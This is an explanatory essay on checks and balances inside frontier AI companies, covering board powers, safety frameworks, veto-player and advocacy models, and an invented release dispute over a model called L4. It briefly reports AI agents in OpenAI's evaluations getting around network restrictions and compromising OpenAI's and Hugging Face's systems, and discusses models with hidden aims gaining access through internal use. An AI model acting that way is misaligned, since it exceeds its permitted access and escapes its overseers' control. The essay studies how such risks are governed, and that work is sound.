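# Checks and balances inside frontier AI companies

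## Who decides inside a frontier AI company, and what do they disagree about?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Checks and balances inside such a company are arrangements that let some people question, delay or stop what others want to do with a model. They include internal test teams, board committees and, in Anthropic's case, a trust that picks directors.

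Checks and balances inside frontier AI companies became a widely known issue in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. The issue returned to the news on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic became a publicly traded company. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked of such companies, "who actually gets to say no?" A company has two broad options. It can divide authority so that no body can act alone, or it can give some people the standing job of arguing against its plans. Choosing between them requires knowing who makes the decisions and what they disagree about.

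### The parties

Six groups matter. "Safety staff" here means employees whose main work is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's models.

| Party | Knows most about | Gains from | Can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, who train the models | Training methods, and odd behaviour along the way | More capable models; a higher share price | At most, their own teams |
| Product managers | Customers, rivals, launch dates | Launches and revenue | At most, their own teams |
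| Safety staff | Test results, weak points in safeguards | Finding real dangers; a higher share price | At most, their own teams |
| Executives | The whole business, through subordinates | Growth, often through large shareholdings | Any employee |
| Directors | What executives and committees report | Fees, reputation, sometimes shares | The chief executive and other officers |
| Shareholders, trust or foundation | Public filings and what directors pass on | Returns, a mission, or both | The directors they elect |

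The people who work most closely with a model have the least power over anyone else's job, while executives control both staffing and budgets. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, two of whom had helped to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents at the software company Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company cited mishandling of sensitive information and that the three called this a pretext. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on long-term dangers, complained on leaving in 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", the processing power its research needed.

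OpenAI and Anthropic are both organised under the law of Delaware, an American state. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. If one class of shares elects particular directors, only that class votes on removing them without cause. Both companies have given special rights over directors to unusual bodies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of its directors. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so trustees who wanted a new one would need directors willing to make the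 change.

Nearly everyone inside a frontier AI company has a financial interest in its commercial success. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported that OpenAI planned in June 2026 to let employees sell shares at a company valuation of $852 billion. A successful launch raises the value of a safety researcher's shares as well as a product manager's. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held more than 240 million shares in September 2026, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that they have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. The pledge weakens their personal financial motive but does not remove it.

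A nonprofit overseer can have a financial stake too. The OpenAI Foundation's interest in the company it oversees was valued at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). When OpenAI announced the plan, it presented the stake as a benefit because the nonprofit's resources for charitable work would grow with the company. But holding back a profitable model could also cost the foundation money.

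### Four decisions

Disputes center on four decisions. The earliest is whether to start a training run, or to continue one that has produced something worrying. Waiting until release can be too late, because AI systems can do damage during training and testing. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), between May and July 2026 agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

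The next stage is internal use, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. A company has its most advanced models before anyone else can use them. It has a strong reason to use them itself, because they can do some of the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, and so speed up the next model. Stix and colleagues worry that a model with hidden aims could gain access and resources this way before anyone noticed. They propose separate checks before internal use, with a dedicated team and an oversight board for those decisions.

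Release is the decision that outsiders see. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it as the last of potentially hundreds, after choices about which tests to run and which incidents to classify as minor. Those earlier choices may leave very little to decide by launch week.

The fourth decision is whether to change the safety framework, the company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which safeguards those capabilities trigger, and who decides. This decision comes up less often than the others, but changing a threshold can settle many later releases, and the company can do it when no particular model is under discussion.

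### Three kinds of disagreement, in one invented case

People who argue over these decisions may disagree about how dangerous a model is, how much danger is acceptable, or who has the authority to decide. An invented example shows how these disagreements can get mixed together.

A developer called Larkfield plans to release a model, L4, in eleven days. Under Larkfield's safety framework, a model counts as "high-risk" if it can break into a well-defended company network without help in at least one in ten attempts. High-risk models may not go on sale without stronger safeguards, which would take ten weeks to build. The safety team runs the test twenty times on a simulated network, and L4 gets in three times. In two of those three runs, it used a password that the test's builders had left in a log file by mistake.

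If all three break-ins count, the success rate is 15 per cent and L4 is over the 10 per cent threshold. If the two with the stray password count as failures, the rate is 5 per cent and L4 is under it. Twenty runs are too few to settle the matter, because the threshold lies inside the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly the range of true rates that fit the result) in both cases. The interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent in the first case and from almost zero to 25 per cent in the second. Two hundred runs would narrow the range a good deal, but the extra runs would take three weeks. Ten successes in 200 runs would give a range of about 2 to 9 per cent, and thirty would give about 10 to 21.

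Running the test more times would not settle the disagreement about the password. The product manager calls the password a fault in the test. The head of safety testing replies that real networks are full of forgotten passwords and that finding them is the skill being tested. This dispute is also factual, but settling it requires evidence about real networks.

Even if everyone agreed that the true rate was 8 per cent, the head of safety testing and the product manager would still disagree about what risk is worth taking. The head of safety testing would wait, because Larkfield chose its threshold when it expected thousands of customers and it now has millions. The product manager would go ahead, because a rival already sells a comparable model and L4 would also help the people who defend networks.

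Frontier AI companies have no shared standard for acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Practice also changes within a single company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* points out that Altman warned in 2019 that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, then made far more capable models available for free a few years later. The change might reflect better knowledge of the danger, a greater willingness to accept it, or both.

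The least visible part of the Larkfield dispute is over who decides whether a model is high-risk, which the framework doesn't specify. Under the framework, the chief executive decides on release after hearing from the head of safety testing, and the board's safety committee must be told of any high-risk model. The head of safety testing considers the classification a measurement, and therefore hers to make, while the chief executive considers it part of his release decision. If she is right, a ten-week delay follows automatically and the committee is told. If he is right, he can place L4 below the high-risk line, and the committee need never be told about it.

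Real rules have gaps like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 90 per cent for its management-level risk committee and 75 per cent for its go/no-go decision procedure, but zero for naming an owner for each risk. Sometimes people argue about who has the authority to decide instead of whether the decision is right. When OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's Pentagon contracts, Altman answered, according to The Decoder, that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were good or bad.

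The three kinds of dispute need different remedies. Further tests can narrow a dispute over facts. A dispute over acceptable risk needs a limit, preferably one that people agreed on before anyone had a launch date to protect, and a dispute over authority needs a written rule. People also disguise one kind as another. It is easier for the product manager to attack the test than to say he would accept the risk anyway, and a safety researcher who distrusts the chief executive may ask for more runs than the question needs. Meanwhile, Larkfield's engineers have been using L4 to write code for six weeks, and nobody recalls anyone formally approving it.

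### What directors owe, and to whom

If the Larkfield dispute reaches the board, the directors' legal duties govern how they handle it. The board manages the company or directs its management, and it hires and fires the executives. Directors owe the company and its stockholders a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith and not for personal advantage, and a duty of care, which means informing themselves before deciding. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that under the "business judgment rule", a court will not second-guess a decision by directors who are careful, honest and mostly free of conflicts, even if it turns out badly. Courts find a breach of the duty of care only when directors were grossly negligent.

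OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company, but under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. The statute doesn't set how much weight each should get. Under its safe harbour, a director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

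A court first ruled on PBC directors' duties in July 2026. Stockholders of a private PBC had challenged a financing that could raise two investors' holding from about 25 to nearly 85 per cent of the company. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court instead held PBC directors to the three-way balance, applied the safe harbour and dismissed the claims. The case did not concern AI safety, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI company. If Larkfield were a PBC, the law would probably protect its directors whether they released L4 or delayed it at the cost of ten weeks' revenue, so PBC status would allow caution without requiring it.

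Directors also owe no duty under the public-benefit provisions to people whom L4 harms. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Listing lowered this threshold enormously for Anthropic. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which 2 per cent of the shares would be worth $30 billion. But stockholders who meet the threshold may well sue because the company was too cautious.

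A company can place tighter limits on its directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires the board to consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, on safety and security issues.

### Advice, consent and veto

People who don't make the final decision can have three kinds of power over it. If they can only give *advice*, the decision-maker must listen but may then do as he likes. Larkfield's head of safety testing has only this power over releases. If their *consent* is required, the decision can't go ahead until they agree, as with some major corporate transactions that need stockholders' consent. If they have a *veto*, the decision goes ahead unless they stop it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has a veto over releases. Transformer's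 *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the committee can halt a release even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it.

One person can hold different powers in different governing bodies. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed the researcher Paul Christiano to its board, he also became a member of that committee and a non-voting observer on the operating company's board, where he can only advise.

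The power to consent and the power to veto can both block a launch, but they have different effects when the body holding them is too busy or poorly informed to respond. If Larkfield needed its safety committee's consent, L4 could not launch until the committee approved it, whereas a committee with only a veto would have to object to stop the launch. A veto's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on what its holder learns, and how soon.

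### What a board can see

Directors usually learn about a model from the people who want to release it. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, and H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, a note for law students, says they can't be expected to verify every detail. They must still read the reports critically, which is hard to do with a report on L4 that gives the success rate as 5 per cent but omits the password.

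Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter, and that Altman gave it inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". Silicon UK's *OpenAI Board 'Not Aware Of ChatGPT Launch'* also reports the reply of Bret Taylor, then the board's chair, that an independent review had found Altman's dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or security. His reply addresses why the directors dismissed Altman, but not Toner's claim about what they had been told.

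Going around the chief executive is risky for a subordinate. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised problems with Altman directly. He responded by bringing human-resources staff to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she decided not to take her concerns to the board. This account comes from Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*.

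Information can also go unreported when nobody is hiding it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Even a fully candid chief executive could not have reported that significance in May.

### Why check from the inside at all?

Leaving these decisions to governments is a problem because a regulator knows less than the company and usually finds out later. Stix and colleagues quote an international scientific report saying that very little is publicly known about internal deployments, so a model may have been in use inside the company for months before an official first sees it at release. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Larkfield's head of safety testing, by contrast, had the log file on the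 day of the test. If she or a committee had the power to act on it, they could do so before the launch.

The weakness of internal checks is that the company that writes the rules can also change them. Larkfield's board could raise the threshold from one attempt in ten to one in five just before the launch, and L4 would comply on either count. In a real case, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability noted in an article carried by Mint. The episode shows how easily a company can alter a promise it has made only to itself, although a mission statement is not a safety framework and new wording need not mean new conduct. OpenAI's commitment on safety decisions is harder to change because the company made it to a state attorney general, who can object if the company departs from it.

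## What is the difference between balancing powers and institutionalising conflict?

A *balance of powers* divides authority among several bodies, so important decisions need the consent of more than one of them. *Institutionalised conflict* gives some people the standing duty, resources and protection to argue against proposed decisions, regardless of who makes them. Larkfield would have a balance of powers if both the chief executive and the head of safety testing had to sign off before L4 could launch. It would have institutionalised conflict if the chief executive still decided alone, but only after an employee with a budget and access to every log had made the strongest case they could against launching.

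These are ideal types, and real companies mix them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes an OpenAI framework in which an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees what they do. This arrangement divides some authority and organises some advice, but it gives nobody the specific job of opposing a launch.

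No published work seems to compare the two designs for AI companies, so this section builds the contrast from political theory and economics. There are proposals for dividing authority, however. Stix and colleagues want a separate team and an oversight board for companies' internal use of AI, while Rosenbacke and colleagues favour several partly independent centres of control across the whole industry, each with its own means of exerting it.

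### Madison's conditions

The classic argument for dividing power comes from James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed American constitution. Madison had concluded that external safeguards could not keep each department of government within its powers, so the government's own structure had to. He argued that each department needs a will of its own, so members of one should have as little say as possible in appointing members of another, and neither should depend on the other for pay. Each department also needs the legal means to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to use those means. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, so that an official who defends the powers of her office out of self-interest also protects the public.

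Madison thought this policy ran through "private as well as public" affairs, so he might have accepted applying it to a company. Larkfield's head of safety testing hardly meets his conditions for a separate power. The chief executive appoints her, sets her pay and can dismiss her, and her shares gain value when a launch succeeds. A veto would give her the means to resist him, but not the independence or the motive.

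Madison allowed an exception that suits technical work. Because judges need unusual qualifications, he put choosing competent ones ahead of making their appointment strictly independent, and relied on permanent tenure to free them from whoever appointed them. A safety chief whom the chief executive could appoint but not remove would be in a similar position.

Madison was wary of an absolute veto because its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested giving the weaker department an ally inside the stronger one, which in a company might mean a safety chief who can speak directly to some of the directors. He was also sceptical of protecting minorities through a self-appointed authority, because it might side with the majority anyway or turn against everyone. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and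 Reiter (2026) raise a related worry about OpenAI and Anthropic, which take billions of dollars from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide, directly or indirectly, how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit. Fried and Reiter think the resulting tension may be unmanageable.

The analogy with government has a serious flaw. Madison considered dependence on the people the primary control on government and called internal checks "auxiliary precautions". The people whom L4 might harm don't elect Larkfield's board, so a company has to rely much more on internal checks.

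### More vetoes, and more of whatever is already happening

Madison explains why officials might defend their powers. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) examines what happens to decisions when several officials can block them. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Tsebelis treats policies as points in a space and assumes that each player prefers policies closer to its ideal. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of such changes but never enlarge it.

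Suppose Larkfield wants to revise its rule that high-risk models wait ten weeks for stronger safeguards. The chief executive would prefer two weeks, the safety committee eight and the head of safety testing twelve. If the change needs approval only from the chief executive and the committee, any figure between six and ten weeks can pass, since both prefer it to ten. If the head of safety testing also has a veto, no change can pass, because she would accept only a longer wait and the chief executive would accept only a shorter one.

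Once those two both hold vetoes, the committee's veto makes no difference, because its ideal lies between theirs and it would welcome any change they both wanted. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Counting the signatures on a launch form can therefore overstate how much checking goes on, especially if the signatories think alike.

Whoever drafts the proposal also has power. If the chief executive can make the committee a take-it-or-leave-it offer, he will propose slightly more than six weeks, which the committee barely prefers to ten. If the committee drafts the proposal, it can get its ideal of eight. Absences also matter when a rule requires a majority of all members. A board of six then needs four votes, so if two directors stand aside because of conflicts of interest, the other four must all agree.

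In general, the status quo is harder to change when there are more veto players or their preferences are further apart. Tsebelis declines to call this good or bad because that depends on whether one likes the status quo. In politics the status quo is usually the existing law, but in a company training a model it may be a process that makes the model more capable every day without anyone having to approve it again.

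The effect of requiring unanimity depends heavily on whether reviewers must agree to stop a run or to continue it. Suppose that three reviewers each independently recognise a dangerous training run with probability 0.8. If all three must agree to stop the run, it stops with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. If the run halts at a checkpoint and all three must agree to continue, it stops with probability 0.992, because only one reviewer needs to recognise the danger.

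Money already spent also gives a company a reason to continue. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, considers a public enterprise whose project has run over budget. Similarly, if a training run has cost $900 million, needs another $100 million and will produce a model worth $300 million, finishing it is profitable even though starting it was a mistake. Managers who foresee this have less reason to control costs at the start. Tirole's remedy is to pass control to a tougher body, such as a finance ministry, when costs overrun. By analogy, Larkfield could pass authority over a run from its head of research to the safety committee when a test result crosses a preset threshold. Tirole adds that his remedy depends on a prime minister who doesn't systematically take over the ministries' decisions. Larkfield's chief executive could likewise undo its version by routinely taking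 over decisions from the head of research and the safety committee.

### What three reviewers are worth

A company might hope that several reviewers will catch what one would miss. Suppose each of three reviewers passes a dangerous model with probability 0.2 and blocks a safe one with probability 0.1, and any one can stop a release. If their errors are independent, all three pass a dangerous model with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, but at least one blocks a safe model with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

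If the three share one source of error, they always make the same mistakes, so the figures return to 0.2 and 0.1 and three reviewers give no more protection than one. For an intermediate case, suppose the reviewers rely on the same evidence and err together in a proportion *c* of cases, and err independently in the rest. They then pass a dangerous model with probability 0.2*c* + 0.008(1 − *c*).

| How often the reviewers share one source of error | Dangerous models that all three pass, per 1,000 | Safe models that at least one blocks, per 1,000 |
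|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 271 |
| In a tenth of cases | 27 | 254 |
| In half of cases | 104 | 186 |
| Always | 200 | 100 |

If reviewers share their errors in even a tenth of cases, the number of dangerous models that get through more than triples. If they share their errors half the time, as in the middle of the table, giving each a veto lets through 104 dangerous models in 1,000. Three fully independent reviewers deciding by majority vote would let through the same number but block only 28 safe models. The vetoes would block more than six times as many safe models.

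At Larkfield the shared source of error could be a single document. If the chief executive, the safety committee and an outside expert all read a report that gives L4's success rate as 5 per cent and leaves out the password, their three opinions amount to little more than one. Outsiders may still reason differently about the same material. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a model couldn't covertly pursue its own aims. The reviewers found important gaps and expect external review to counter confirmation bias and conflicted incentives. But an outsider who sees only the company's test results can't correct for a test the company never ran.

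### Why pay two people to disagree?

Someone has to look for bad news before anyone can act on it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why an organisation might want to hire people to argue for opposite sides instead of asking one impartial person to investigate. Tirole had sketched the argument in the 1992 lecture on which his 1993 paper is based, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restated and extended it in *Sequential Advocacy*.

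To apply the model to Larkfield, suppose the company can delay L4, release it to everyone, or release it only to a few trusted customers. Evidence of danger favours delay and evidence of safety favours a full release. If nobody finds either, or if both are found and cancel out, the limited release is best. Searching for one kind of evidence takes an investigator effort worth *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. The company cannot verify how hard anyone searched or write a contract about the quality of evidence, so it can tie pay only to the final decision.

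Let *K* be 12 and *x* be 0.6, and suppose Larkfield pays a single investigator 100 whenever its decision departs from the limited release. If he looks only for danger, he expects 60 in pay, which leaves 48 after subtracting 12 for effort. If he looks for both kinds of evidence, he is paid only when he finds exactly one. That happens with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so he expects 48 in pay, which leaves 24 after subtracting 24 for effort. The second search takes more effort and could cancel what he found in the first, so he does only one.

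Paying him for the limited release as well doesn't solve the problem, because he could then collect a payment for doing nothing. Tirole reports that when *x* is greater than one half, no payment based on the decision will make one person search in both directions.

Letting the investigator conceal evidence makes him work harder. He would now earn 100 unless both searches failed, so his expected pay would be 84, or 60 after subtracting effort. But in the 36 per cent of cases where he found evidence on both sides, he would conceal half of it. Larkfield would then delay L4 or release it to everyone when the full evidence supported the compromise.

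Now suppose Larkfield hires two advocates. One earns 50 only if the company delays, and the other earns 50 only if it releases L4 to everyone. Each wins when she finds evidence for her side and her opponent doesn't, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Her expected pay is 12, which just covers her effort. The general formula for the reward is *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)]. Both advocates have a reason to search, and Larkfield gets evidence on both sides for no more than the cost of finding it.

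In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders arrives at a similar division of labour on psychological grounds. He argues that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about its dangers. If he is right, even an investigator with perfectly designed pay might need an opponent.

The order of argument can matter too. In a model by Beniers and colleagues, the advocates search for evidence over two periods. If the advocate for release finds good evidence early, the advocate for delay can at best achieve the compromise, so she may give up unless the company also rewards her for a compromise. When the advocates search in turn, the company can set the second one's reward after seeing what the first one found. This costs less, but the company must either wait longer or accept a less thorough search. Larkfield would face that choice with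 only eleven days until launch.

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI companies poorly. In the model, advocates work only for the reward, and the company can't pay for evidence directly. If Larkfield could pay 20 for each sound piece of evidence, one investigator would be as good as two. Safety staff also usually care about the danger itself and about their reputations, and competent colleagues can often recognise a good test. The better a company can judge the quality of an investigation, the less it needs opposed advocates to get a good one.

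### A conflict without an end

Economists value opponents for the evidence they produce. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the political theorist Chantal Mouffe instead argued that opposition should last because every consensus excludes somebody and conflicts over values have no final, rational solution. She concluded that politics should turn enemies into adversaries, people who fight over what their shared principles require but accept each other's right to fight.

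Her argument applies to the part of the L4 dispute that no test can resolve, which is how much risk to accept. If the company declared the question settled, the losing side would probably keep disagreeing in private. A permanent right to reopen the question under known rules would keep that disagreement useful.

Critics who favour deliberation, including the political theorist Andrew Knops, reply that Mouffe depends on the kind of reasoned agreement she rejects. Adversaries can share rules only if they have agreed on them, and it is hard to see how they did so without giving each other reasons. There are also practical objections. Whether L4 should get credit for using the stray password is partly a factual question, and treating it as a clash of values would make it easy to leave the facts unexamined. Mouffe was also writing about democracies, where the losers can try to repeal a law at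 the next election, whereas Larkfield may not be able to undo a harmful release.

### L4 under each design

Suppose Larkfield adopts a balance of powers. The head of safety testing classifies models, the chief executive decides on releases, and any high-risk launch also needs the safety committee's consent. She counts all three break-ins, classifies L4 as high-risk and sends it for ten weeks of work on safeguards. The chief executive can't overrule her, but he can bargain, perhaps by offering a limited release or more staff for her team.

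This settles who decides about the password, but nobody has found out how common such passwords are in real networks. Larkfield has avoided a dangerous launch if she is right and lost ten weeks for nothing if she is wrong, and it may never know which. The engineers still use L4 to write code, because the new rules require consent for a launch but do not cover internal use.

Under institutionalised conflict, the chief executive keeps the decision, but Larkfield appoints a member of the safety staff to oppose the launch and has the product manager defend it. She reads the logs and reports the password herself. Then she examines twenty customers' networks and finds forgotten passwords in seven. The product manager answers with tests in which ordinary monitoring software caught L4 within minutes. After a week of argument, the chief executive understands the danger far better than he did when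 he had only a single percentage. But he can still launch L4 on the original date, and may well do so if he has already promised it to customers.

### How a balance of powers could fail

If the chief executive and the head of safety testing both hold vetoes and want opposite things, they will deadlock. This may be safe when it keeps a model from being released, but a training run that continues by default will keep going. Deadlock also gives the stronger party a reason to remove the check. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied upper houses and similar bodies in democracies, and found that the restrictive ones were more likely to be weakened or abolished unless their political make-up stayed close to that of the main chamber. If companies behave similarly, a safety committee whose members think differently from the executives may not last, while one whose members think like them may last for years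 without checking anything.

Sharing a decision among more people can also weaken each person's sense of responsibility, and afterwards each can truthfully point out that the others signed too. A reviewer who knows that two colleagues will look at L4 may look less carefully, which the arithmetic of independent errors doesn't account for. If each of the three becomes careless enough to miss 60 per cent of dangerous models, 21.6 per cent will get past all three, compared with 20 per cent for one careful reviewer.

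Bodies that are meant to check each other can collude without meeting in secret. For example, the safety committee might pass L4 in return for more computing power for safety research, and each side could think the bargain fair. Battaglini and Bénabou's *Political Activism, Trust, and Coordination* finds, in a theoretical model of lobbying, that several lobbyists who share information and coordinate are equivalent to one. Checking bodies that agree on their position beforehand could likewise amount to a single check. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends a unit that tests the company's controls and reports to the board, but warns that senior managers can capture it.

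A veto may even make capture more likely. A chief executive who can tolerate a sharp critic as an adviser might prefer someone more agreeable in a role that can stop a launch. An adviser who spots the stray password and has to argue about it could be more useful than a veto-holder who never notices it.

### How institutionalised conflict could fail

An advocate has an incentive to leave out evidence that hurts her side. If the safety testing team discovers that L4 fails completely on a second simulated network, the person opposing the launch may not mention it. Tirole expects such concealment to make the compromise option too common, because when one side hides the evidence that would have defeated it and the other side has found nothing, the decision-maker sees no reason to move away from the compromise. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) finds a similar trade-off with a single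 adviser. The more she disagrees with the decision-maker, the harder she works to find information and the less of it she reveals.

*Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) shows, in another model, that an opponent with separate access to the evidence makes concealment less attractive. The benefit depends on the opponent's information being independent, the same condition that made three reviewers better than one. Two advocates working from the product team's summary would miss the same things, however vigorously they argued.

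Polarisation is likely to develop more slowly. The advocate who opposed L4 will probably oppose L5 and L6, and eventually the product managers will be able to predict her position before she has seen the results. If she concedes that the test was faulty, she may lose standing with her own side. The two sides could go from being what Mouffe calls adversaries to being enemies, and the product managers would then take a warning about a real danger as part of the same old dispute.

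Dissent can also be just for show. A chief executive who has already decided on a launch could appoint a junior employee to oppose it, give him two days and record the debate in the minutes. Experiments suggest that people respond differently to assigned and sincere dissent. People may also be too afraid to use a formal right to object. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-run effort to build highly capable AI, notes that fear of retaliation has often kept American officials from using their agencies' dissent channels.

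### Advocates need a judge

Courts can use partisan lawyers because someone else gives the verdict. The advocates model also has a separate decision-maker, who Tirole assumes "somehow" makes the best choice given the information. He admits that this is a strong assumption. In an AI company, the decision-maker may be a chief executive with a launch date to meet, a large shareholding and a rival about to release a similar product.

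A biased judge can also reduce the amount of evidence that advocates gather. In the example above, the advocate for delay had a 24 per cent chance of winning a reward of 50, so her expected reward just matched her effort of 12. If the chief executive ignores her half the times she ought to win, her chance falls to 12 per cent and her expected reward to 6, so she stops searching. To outsiders, it would then look as if Larkfield had appointed a critic who had found nothing wrong with L4.

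The judge also has to understand the advocates. Beniers and colleagues summarise earlier work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts on decision-makers who depend on interested parties for information. A sophisticated decision-maker understands the parties' motives and draws conclusions from what they leave out. If the product manager had every log and said nothing about how L4 got in, a sophisticated judge would ask. An unsophisticated decision-maker learns only what the parties tell him. He therefore has a greater need for opposed advocates, but is also less able to weigh what they say.

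Larkfield's safety committee would probably make a better judge than its chief executive if it could stop a launch and heard both advocates before deciding. With a veto, the committee could grant the delay that one advocate argued for, and the hearing would give it more information than a single figure of 5 per cent. But if the chief executive chose the committee's members, Madison's objection to one department appointing another would apply to the committee as well.

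## Who can approve or stop a model inside each company?

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive weighs the arguments about a dangerous model. OpenAI's chief executive decides after safety staff advise him, while Anthropic's needs a second official to agree. Directors of either company can step in, but whether they do depends heavily on what the company's safety framework requires managers to tell them.

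### OpenAI: safety staff advise and management decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as the ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. A model with High capability must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one with Critical capability must also have them during development, including training.

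Suppose L4 belonged to OpenAI and might count as High. Staff would report on what L4 can do and how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a team of safety leaders from different parts of the company, would then consider whether those safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It could recommend approving the launch, testing further or building stronger protections. The SAG might well ask for two hundred test runs, since L4 has had only twenty.

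The recommendation would then go to OpenAI's leadership, which here means the chief executive or someone he designates. He could order the extra runs or launch L4 on schedule against the group's advice.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review such decisions and demand reports about them, and the board can reverse them. The committee can also veto a release, but it acts last. If the SAG and the chief executive agree that the break-ins with the stray password shouldn't count, the directors may not see any dispute to investigate. The SAG's members are also employees whom executives can dismiss, and their recommendations may partly reflect what they think the chief executive will accept.

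### Anthropic: a second approval

Anthropic's process centres on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires each report to assess the dangers of the company's models and explain why the benefits justify them. Anthropic's experts write a draft, colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) give final approval to the assessment and any development or deployment plans that follow from it.

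After approving a report, the two officials must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback. Including the feedback is a useful protection. At Larkfield, the safety committee would have learned about the stray password this way if someone had mentioned it in writing.

The RSO is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions about models, checks major contracts against the policy, monitors whether safety work has enough resources, and makes judgment calls when the policy's meaning is unclear. Nobody at Larkfield had this last power, so its chief executive and head of safety testing could both claim the right to classify L4.

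The policy doesn't specify who appoints or removes the RSO, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. Since both must approve, either can presumably block a plan. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can probably resist a chief executive better than a hired manager could. But he also holds a founder's shares, and two people who started a company together may judge its risks similarly, in which case the second approval adds little.

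At Anthropic, the board and the trust normally learn of a decision only after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. Their approval becomes necessary when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar dangers. Suppose a rival's model breaks into networks in 6 per cent of attempts and L4 would do so in 8 per cent. Larkfield's product manager could argue that launching L4 adds only two percentage points to the success rate.

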